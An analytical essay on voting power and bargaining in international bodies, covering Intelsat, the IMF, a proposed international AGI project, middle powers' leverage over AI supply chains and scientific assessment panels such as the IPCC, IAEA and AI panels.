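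The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, because they needed only a simple majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States also needed some European support. On certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 if the members had not decided within sixty days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them, because the other three allies had just enough votes to meet the lower requirement. The United States had insisted on including those three in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

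If each bloc votes together, the Banzhaf index works out as follows.

| | United States | European members | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes in 1964 | 61.0% | 30.5% | 8.5% |
| Power over ordinary decisions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power over important decisions | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Power after sixty days, where the lower requirement applied | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The sixty-day rule therefore took away more than half of Europe's power over these decisions and gave most of what Europe lost to three smaller allies, Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States still could not act alone. When new members joined and everyone's share shrank, the three allies' combined share fell below 8.5, but the United States could turn to the new members for support.

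Under the agreement, members had to try for unanimity first, and they took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because a European government that knew its objection would lose its force after sixty days had good reason to settle earlier. But the members may have agreed simply because they wanted the same satellites.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the 1964 agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements. The new agreement took effect in February 1973. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), it needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so the agreement that ended its control could not take effect without its consent.

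Under the new voting rules, reproduced in JAXA's *Article IX*, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, which helped the small ones most. If the United States had accounted for 52 per cent of the use and there had been 24 other governors, each would have gained half a percentage point, raising a governor with 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

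A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could defeat a proposal under the first rule, but it could no longer block a decision alone. The other governors could still adopt the proposal under the second rule unless at least three of them sided with the United States.

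Intelsat completed its global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Governments privatised it in 2001. By then, cables and other satellite systems had taken much of its business, and the United States cared less about winning favour in developing countries now that the Cold War was over.

The case is good evidence that a state with a large technical lead will sometimes accept a voting threshold it cannot reach alone. But the members were sharing a profitable service that endangered nobody, and the armed forces had their own satellites for secret communications. An American government would probably find it harder to let allies vote on a system with great military value.

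### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF has used weighted voting since the 1940s. Each of its 191 members has a few basic votes, plus votes in proportion to its quota, the money it commits. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, but some need 70 or 85 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*.

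When a decision requires 85 per cent of the votes, any member or group with more than 15 per cent can block it. The United States is the only member with enough votes to do this alone. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together have 16.4 per cent, which is also enough, while Brazil, Russia, India and China fall short with 13.5 per cent. No rule names the United States as a veto holder, so it keeps its veto only while its share stays above 15 per cent.

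Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of every member at thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent. Some of the results are below.

| | United States | Japan | China | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.22% | 0.14% |
| Power at a threshold of 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.05% | 0.13% |
| Power at a threshold of 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.58% | 0.22% |

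Under a simple majority, the United States has much more power than its votes suggest, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs suggest. Power comes closest to matching votes at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent. At 58 per cent, the American share of power is 16.93 per cent. Only about 26 per cent of possible groups of members can pass a proposal at that threshold, compared with roughly half under a simple majority.

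The index is useful for simple majorities but a poor guide to vetoes. At 85 per cent, it gives the United States and Japan equal power, although only the United States has a veto, because it is calculated as if governments voted at random. If 191 governments did so, they would hardly ever reach 85 per cent, and when they did they would usually only just reach it, so losing any large member's vote would defeat the proposal. In practice, governments usually build wide support before a vote. If every other member is in favour, an American refusal blocks the decision but a Japanese one does not.

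Petróczy suggests adjusting the threshold because weights are hard to change. China had about 18 per cent of the world economy in 2023 but little more than 6 per cent of the IMF's votes, according to DT Next's *The IMF files*. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official, says in that article that "if somebody rises, somebody has to go down." Members approved a general increase in quotas in 2023, which would leave the American share unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Even this increase had not taken effect by October 2026, when the US government was still seeking approval from Congress (IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*).

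Lowering the IMF's voting threshold to 58 per cent would end the United States' veto, but it would require amending the IMF's founding treaty. An amendment needs a double majority of three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, which still lets the United States block the change.

This rigidity may help to keep the United States in the IMF. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* points out that President Trump withdrew the country from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF. The veto is only part of the explanation, because Washington also gets its way without a vote. In 2025 its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the IMF spent too much effort on climate and gender. The IMF then cut back that work under American pressure, and it appointed his former chief of staff to its second-highest post. This resembles the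 informal control that Stone described.

Other members also have influence that their votes don't explain. By unwritten convention, the head of the IMF has always been a European. In April 2026 the IMF's ministerial committee agreed that the selection should be open and based on merit. The committee works by consensus, so the Europeans accepted this too, according to *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026).

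### An international project to build AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has adapted Intelsat's rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together and stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential suppliers to the chip industry, which would give them bargaining power. Other countries and companies could buy in later. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the equity and limited access to the project's AI. Members would exclude all other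 countries from trade in AI.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated according to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

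The requirement for two-thirds of the votes might restrain the United States very little. Companies could own equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet the requirement alone. The United States might start in that position, because the project would sell the 23 per cent in stages. If countries bought more than one of those 23 points, it would fall short of two-thirds. But the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing might not carry votes either, since MacAskill's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If those shares and the companies' 23 per cent were both excluded, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent.

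The founders' majority would then be the only restraint. Six of the nine would have to agree, so the United States would need five partners, and any four founders could block it. The support of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not be enough for it to win, while the four chip suppliers could block it by voting together. If the United States has two-thirds of the votes, there are 93 winning groups of founders. The United States is critical to all of them, and each other founder is critical to 35. On the Banzhaf index, the United States would therefore have about 25 per cent of the power over major decisions, every other founder would have about 9 per cent whatever its investment, and countries that joined later would have none.

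However, the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out the founders' majority and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. With 67.5 per cent of the votes, the United States could choose the company that builds AGI, release the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model) and amend the treaty without any other member's support. This may be an oversight, but anyone who used the draft would have to correct it.

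The default rules for when the founders disagree are also uneven. A model stays unreleased if they disagree about releasing it, which protects the junior members. But disagreement also blocks enforcement of the treaty, so the United States could always prevent action against itself. The list of major decisions leaves out starting or pausing a training run, which may be the most important safety question. The United States would decide this alone unless the policy on safe development that the draft calls for, which needs a two-thirds majority, set conditions for pausing.

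### Switches and divided weights

MacAskill doesn't rely only on votes, because a government that was about to control AGI might ignore them. He worries in particular that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had succeeded. He therefore proposes putting half of the computing power in other founding countries and giving the leaders of all the founders access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If it proves technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

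Switches and divided weights would reduce what the leader gained from a breach, rather than threaten to end cooperation afterwards. This difference matters more if the winner might have no reason to fear anyone later.

The switches would have to work against the state that hosts half of the machines. MacAskill's note doesn't settle whether one leader could use the switch alone. If one leader could, every founder would have a veto over the whole project, and a hostile government would need to bribe or hack only one of them. If several had to act together, the United States might have time to disconnect the switches.

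Dividing the weights protects a stored copy better than one in daily use, because a model can't run unless its weights are in usable form on the chips. While the model runs, the hardware would have to keep the weights from the people who operate it. The two-thirds rule would also let six of the other founders unlock the weights without the United States, which an American president might well object to.

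### Reasons and doubts

MacAskill proposes the project mainly to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks, partly because each would fear domination by the others. He also wants the project to be far enough ahead of its rivals that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He gives the United States 52 per cent because he thinks it would refuse a smaller share, and because the likely alternative is that it dominates AI anyway.

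He calls the note work in progress that he doesn't plan to pursue, and says its details are almost certainly wrong. His main doubts are that such a body would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He also admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people. His plan would let China buy shares but not become a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept that.

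Excluding China is probably the plan's most serious problem for safety. China would have to either stop building frontier AI independently, in return for a minority stake in an American-led project, or lose its trade in AI. If it refused, the project would have a determined rival and less room to slow down. The plan would also speed up AI at first, since MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts this in exchange for more control later, but that control would depend on safeguards that nobody has tested.

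Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft is temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat after a decade in which everyone had expected its lead to shrink. If AGI widened the American lead, the other founders would have much less bargaining power when negotiating the permanent arrangements.

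## Seats and bargaining power of junior members

A junior member's influence in an international body depends on its seat (the rights the rules give it) and its bargaining power (what it can offer or withhold regardless of the rules). A state may have much of one and little of the other. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would almost certainly keep it out of any United Nations body on AI. Kenya would have a full vote in such a body but could withhold very little that the United States or China needs.

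### Seats that a state can earn

The Antarctic Treaty, the Arctic Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all have grades of membership, but they differ in who can move up.

| Body | Lower seat | Higher seat | Test for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Party that may attend meetings | Consultative party, which shares in decisions | Substantial research in Antarctica, as judged by the existing consultative parties |
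| Arctic Council | Observer | Member state | None, because only the eight states with Arctic territory can be members |
| IAEA Board of Governors | Elected governor, for two years | Designated governor, for one year at a time | Being among the most advanced nuclear states in the world or in a region, as judged by the outgoing Board |

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and keep their decision rights permanently. A state that joins later has these rights, known as consultative status, only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station or sending an expedition. Poland was the first to qualify, in 1977. The Netherlands qualified in 1990 without its own station by working from a Polish one. Of nearly sixty parties, 29 now have consultative status.

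Consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty gives a state considerable power. Consultative parties decide by consensus, and each may send inspectors to any other state's station at any time. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify a convention that would have allowed mining, and two years later the parties agreed to ban it. Both countries were original signatories with territorial claims, so a newcomer might have had less success. Admitting new consultative parties also helped to protect the treaty from its critics. In 1983 Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations against leaving Antarctica to a small group of states. The consultative parties admitted India and Brazil that year and China in 1985, which deprived Malaysia of its most powerful potential allies.

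The Antarctic test is weak because existing members apply it by consensus, so any one of them can block a qualified applicant. Applications from Canada and Belarus have stalled in recent years amid disputes over the war in Ukraine, although Canada does a lot of polar research.

Observers in the Arctic Council cannot become members. The thirteen non-Arctic states with observer status may attend meetings, join working groups and help to fund projects, though they normally may not pay more than half of a project's budget. China, India and Japan became observers in 2013, after accepting the Arctic states' sovereignty over the region. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples have a stronger position as permanent participants. They sit with the ministers, and the member states must consult them fully before deciding, but, like observers, they have no vote.

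Observer status gave no decision rights, but some observers gained them outside the Council because of their fishing fleets. The five states with coasts on the central Arctic Ocean wanted to stop commercial fishing there before it began. They needed the cooperation of China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, whose fleets could have fished in those waters. All four became full parties to the 2018 agreement, along with Iceland.

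The IAEA's Board has 35 governors. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, and the assembly of all members elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so an elected governor from a small state can affect the outcome. In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China, both designated, voted against, so at least eight of the 19 votes in favour came from elected governors. The main advantage of designation is that a state can keep its seat, whereas elected governors normally have to step down after their term.

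Politics can override the technical test for seats on the IAEA's Board. South Africa had the most advanced nuclear industry in Africa, but in 1977 the Board gave its designated seat to Egypt because of apartheid. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal once took turns in seats reserved for uranium producers, until an amendment abolished those seats in 1973. A state that got a seat in an AI body by supplying chips or machines might lose it in the same way once others could supply them.

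### What junior members could withhold

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands seems to have more power over AI than almost any other junior member. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tests this on negotiations from 2022 to 2024, when the United States pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of an older type of machine to China. He argues that a state can use such an asset as leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace it, would lose more than the state would if supply stopped, and could not force the state to give in by retaliating.

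ASML meets the first condition but probably not the others. Washington could have imposed its own controls on the machines under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. Dylan asked former American officials why they had waited. Several mentioned the value of alliances, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. The Dutch did get a gradual timetable, but the two governments had agreed it in advance. The United States also restricted its own toolmakers first, which it wanted to do anyway. The evidence is limited because the Dutch never threatened a stoppage, so nobody knows how American officials would have reacted to one.

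Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego, and that Europe provided less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. The Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against it. The United States can also retaliate in other fields. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the earlier talks. Stopping ASML's exports would seriously damage American AI companies, but it would probably hurt the Netherlands more.

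South Korea and Taiwan have similar assets in memory chips and chip fabrication. In October 2025 the Korean company SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory production for 2026. No other country could replace Taiwan's chip factories within a few years. But both governments depend on these exports and on American protection, so halting exports would probably hurt them even more than it would hurt the United States. They can bargain over investment instead. In January 2026 Taiwan obtained lower American tariffs, and its companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Once those companies have built factories there, Taiwan will have less bargaining power from its ability to withhold chips.

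Cheap electricity and land attract data centres. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kazakhstan signed a deal in 2026 to build a "data centre valley". The deal is worth up to $10 billion and involves the chip designer Nvidia. A host that refuses a permit loses the investment, while the company can usually build elsewhere. Cutting off the power after construction would harm the company more but deter other investors. Hosts would have much more bargaining power if they also controlled shut-off switches like those MacAskill proposes.

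Developers also want access to foreign markets, which gives regulators some influence. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. Some scholars think a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers fuller documentation, so European rules hardly affect how it builds the model. Others reply that the EU's code of practice covers the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Even if the second view is right, banning a leading model would deprive European firms of a tool their competitors have. The developer would lose sales, but Europe might well lose more. Smaller demands, such as prompt incident reports, are easier to enforce because complying is cheaper for a company than leaving the market.

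Junior members train many of the people who work on frontier AI, but Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* says the two leading powers have nearly 70 per cent of the world's top researchers. A democratic government can hardly order its citizens home from California. It can offer them good jobs at home, which does no harm but takes years to have much effect.

Testing expertise has had more immediate value for Britain. Its AI Security Institute has had early access to American models because it is good at finding their faults. If the institute stopped testing them, developers would lose a useful partner, but Britain would no longer see what they were building. Britain therefore gains more by offering its expertise than by threatening to withhold it. Other states could also benefit from that expertise through the network of AI safety institutes. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary,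 Liz Kendall, said that the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

A state on good terms with both leading powers might mediate between them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's WAICO three weeks later. The US State Department has since warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they engage substantively with rival initiatives. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) suggests that India use the rivalry to help define an AI "incident" before Washington and Beijing define it themselves. The two governments have not needed a mediator so far. Before their September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met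 for about eight hours in New York. Either power would lose little if an offer to mediate were withdrawn, but a state that keeps offering may lose the trust of both.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the order made no exception for allies. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, days after launching them. Its older models stayed available.

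The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen this technique used to find only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. It had an interest in saying so, but the government didn't publish a competing account at the time. Britain's institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch, yet the order applied to British users too.

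The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that the episode added to frustration among European allies, who had been asking for access to Mythos because it could find security flaws that attackers might use. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, said she would go to NATO's July summit partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. Officials expected the summit's closing statement to mention AI only briefly. A former head of NATO cyber policy said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The junior members could complain at NATO, but they preferred to talk in private.

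Their bargaining power seems to have done little to end the cut-off. Casteels writes that Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiating with Anthropic. American customers had lost the models too, so there was pressure at home to restore them. An order that exempted Americans would meet less resistance and could last longer. It would also do more harm once foreign hospitals and banks relied on the newest models. Few could have relied on them by the time of this cut-off, which came within days of their launch.

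The order is weak evidence that the United States would use access to coerce its allies, since it applied to US citizens and its stated purpose was security. It is much stronger evidence that an ally can lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Even a promise of advance notice might not have helped, since officials would probably have called the situation an emergency.

The episode also shows that junior members' aims can conflict. They want a leading power to hold back dangerous models, but they demanded access when it held one back. In the earlier example, a member that votes for the ninety-day delay also keeps the new model from its own power grid defenders during that time. Junior members might accept the delay more readily if a few of their experts could use the model in the meantime.

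### Bargaining as a bloc

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, summed up the case for joint action in January 2026 when he said that middle powers not at the table would be "on the menu" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers*). A government that negotiates alone faces the leading power's full strength. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that Washington gets more from pressing countries one by one than it would from a cohesive group. The Netherlands, for example, had to deal with the United States largely by itself.

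Supporters disagree about what a bloc should ask for. *Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations, would have the EU lead a group that might include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Its first aim would be guaranteed access to frontier models, and its members would share the expense of developing alternatives. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, would have allies use their positions in the supply chain to bargain jointly for access. *Digital swing states* adds a threat to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricts its own.

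The main danger for any such bloc is that the leading power buys off a member. Suppose five states supply similar parts. If all five stop selling, the leader loses 30. If even one keeps selling, it loses only 4. The bloc demands concessions worth 4 to each member, or 20 in all, which the leader would rather grant than lose 30. But it can do better by offering one supplier 6 to keep selling, which brings its total loss to 10 (the 6 it offers plus the 4 it loses when the others stop). The defector gets 6 instead of 4, and the other four get nothing.

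The result changes if each state supplies a different part and the leader needs all of them. Buying off the Netherlands would not help the leader if Japan still withheld chemicals and South Korea still withheld memory. A bloc of complementary suppliers is therefore harder to split than a bloc of competing ones. But each member can hold out for a larger share, since the bloc can't deliver a settlement without that member.

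Several critics doubt that middle powers agree on enough to form a bloc. Dye (2026) argues from history in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* that they lack the shared ideology a lasting coalition needs. Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* notes that the United States used to bring such countries together, and that some of the newer middle powers are authoritarian. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain stayed out of a September 2026 statement by other leaders on controlling frontier models. Even the European Union found it hard to act together over ASML. According to IEP Bocconi, the EU's largest members were more worried about American subsidies that threatened their car industries, and saw ASML as something to trade for relief.

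Anton Leicht doubts that treaties can bind Washington, and in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* he also argues that middle powers harm themselves by trying to steer American AI development. He says a threat to chip supplies would be "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might still make one. He also discusses a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks the organisations are honest about what controlling American development would take, but argues that any member that defected would gain greatly and that there would be no way to back down. He would rather have middle powers prepare for misuse of AI and protect their own economies.

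In June 2026, during the cut-off, Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that only a frontier model of their own would fully protect middle powers from losing access. He estimated that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need roughly three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding tools. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate on intelligence or Ukraine. Leicht expects no treasury to pay for it, and prefers that allies make themselves useful in an American-led supply chain.

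A bloc that tried to stop American or Chinese companies from training new models would probably fail, as the sceptics argue. The leading power would resist strongly, and each member would have good reason to make a separate deal. A bloc has a better chance with demands that the leader can easily meet, such as prompt warnings of incidents, places for foreign testers, or fair notice before a cut-off. The leader might grant these to avoid a quarrel, and would gain little by offering members inducements to drop them. The same states would also have to decide whether to use their limited bargaining power to seek access or safety, and most of the proposals put access first.

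### Who pays

A bloc that agreed on its aims would still have to divide the costs. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why small members tend to pay too little. An alliance provides a public good, so every member benefits whether or not it has paid. The largest member usually gains most, so it keeps paying for more after the others have as much as they are willing to pay for.

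Suppose a leader and a junior member fund safety tests whose results protect both. When they have spent a total of G, one more unit of spending is worth 9/G to the leader and 3/G to the junior. Each member pays for another unit only if it is worth at least 1 to that member. The leader therefore keeps paying until G reaches 9. By then another unit is worth only a third to the junior, so the junior contributes nothing, though it gets a quarter of the benefits. Together they should spend 12, the point at which the combined value of another unit, 12/G, falls to 1, so their total spending is 3 too low.

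Olson and Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO's figures for 1964, when countries with larger economies generally spent a larger share of their income on defence. Portugal was an exception because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. Later studies found that the pattern weakened from the late 1960s, as NATO relied more on conventional forces, which protect the country that has them more than they protect its allies. In 2025 Poland and the Baltic states spent a larger share of their income on defence than the United States did, because they are close to Russia. Defence budgets also leave out some of what small allies contribute, such as land for bases and the risk of being attacked because of those bases.

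The theory applies best to AI work that benefits everybody, such as published safety research. It applies less well to testing. Britain pays for its institute partly because its officials learn things that others don't and its experts gain early access. A leader's spending also can't always replace a junior member's effort. For example, extra testing in California will not undo the damage if another country lets a dangerous model leak from a badly guarded data centre.

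Sharing costs can only help states so much in building AI models, because the sums involved are so large. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expected to spend over $700 billion on capital in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that. Testing institutes cost far less, so a junior member's contribution to one can make a real difference.

A body could encourage those contributions with a rule like the Antarctic one, giving a vote on technical matters to any state that maintained a competent testing programme. States that paid for testing would then have a vote that free riders lacked. Independent experts would have to judge the programmes against published criteria to avoid the Canadian problem. Poor countries would also need a way to qualify. Several African states, for example, could run one institute together and share its vote, much as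 the Netherlands qualified by working from a Polish station.

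## Technical bodies that establish the facts

Britain can test American models because it has a good institute and the companies give it access. Most junior members have neither advantage. They must rely on what the leading powers tell them about AI or on a technical body of experts or inspectors. Leading powers have sometimes accepted such bodies in fields where they would never have accepted a vote.

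### Why a strong state would let others check

Governments can accept a finding more easily than an order, because they can still do what they intended if they dislike the finding. A leading power may also want other states to believe what it says about itself, and its own word isn't enough to convince them.

Suppose a junior member thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a new American model is safe. The US government would call the model safe either way, so its assurance does not change that estimate. But if an independent institute passes 95 per cent of safe models and only 20 per cent of unsafe ones, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to (0.6 × 0.95)/(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88 per cent. If everyone knows that the US government can turn half of the institute's failures into passes, a pass raises the chance to only 71 per cent. Open interference therefore reduces the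 trust that the US government gains from the test. Secret interference has no such effect until somebody discovers it, so junior members need to know how the institute works as well as what it concludes.

A leading power can interfere at several points between the evidence and the political response.

| Stage | What the experts need | What a leading power can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A question to answer | Exclude subjects it wants to keep private |
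| Appointments | Competent and independent members | Block candidates or nominate loyal ones |
| Budget | Money for staff, travel and equipment | Pay late or stop paying |
| Access | Data, models and sites | Refuse, or show only what suits it |
| Approval of text | Freedom to publish what they found | Delay, soften or delete passages |
| Response | Nothing more, since states now decide | Reject the finding or ignore it |

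Interference is hardest to prove when it happens early in the fact-finding, because a government that keeps experts away from the evidence leaves no finding to check. When a government rejects a published finding, anyone can compare its reasons with the evidence.

### Climate science and government approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments considerable control over its text. Scientists assess published research in very long reports, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line. The process usually takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). The summary must agree with the full report, so a government can get a finding removed from the summary but cannot reverse it. In 2014, for example, governments deleted charts of emissions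 by countries' income group from the summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. Some developing countries had feared that others would use the charts in negotiations.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common starting point for the UN climate convention they signed two years later. Small island states have the same formal right as the United States to object to a sentence in a report, but rich countries supply most of the research and many of the authors, and a delegation of two people can hardly follow several negotiations at once. Powerful governments also influence appointments. In 2002 the United States backed a challenger to the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, and the challenger won. A year earlier, the oil company ExxonMobil had asked the White House whether the United States could have Watson replaced.

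Approving a text does not commit a government to it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report they had requested on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, and the conference welcomed only its "timely completion". In January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave the IPCC.

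### Nuclear inspectors and unequal duties

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material and visit sites to check whether particular states are keeping their promises. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it, a process known as safeguards. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have no such duty. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection but may withhold others on national security grounds.

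Junior members bargained over this inequality before accepting it. West Germany and Japan complained in the 1960s that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage to American competitors. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspections. The offer excluded American weapons but met part of the commercial objection.

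IAEA inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aim to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. Such checks help Japan, for instance, run a large civilian nuclear industry without its neighbours assuming that it is building weapons. They work less well for undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA's members then agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

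The United States rejected the inspectors' findings when it wanted to invade Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The inspectors could not prevent the war, but their findings made it easier for France and Russia to defend their refusal to authorise it. Washington later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave up in 2005 because it lacked support on the IAEA's Board.

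IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter sites and take samples, whereas the IPCC's scientists depend on what others have published. So do the two international panels on AI, although governments do not approve the AI panels' texts.

### Two panels on AI

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development may each nominate a member of its advisory panel. In July 2025, according to the British government's list of members, China's nominee was a professor and the American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The nominees advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home, but he has full editorial control. When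 the Irish nominee thought the 2024 interim report "excessively negative", he could publish a dissent but not block the text.

Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the interim report relied only on published sources and could not use secret or proprietary data. They suggested that an independent group keep producing a fast, narrow report of this kind. They thought the UN should copy the IPCC and involve governments in the drafting, since governments take a text more seriously when they have helped write it.

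In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose findings need no government's approval. A European speaker welcomed the consensus behind the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list; the members include two Americans and two Chinese (AP, 2026).

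The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved that list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, a sign that the United States might not accept its findings. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee was too close to the Russian state, and that Britain asked the members to publish their working procedures.

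The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its members can assess a civilian agent that breaks into computers but not an army's use of the same agent. Its funding is another weakness. The United Nations cut its budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent and was short of cash because some members pay late or not in full. The Panel's secretariat has relied on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund. A few donors could leave the Panel short of money by withholding their contributions, which the United States could not easily do.

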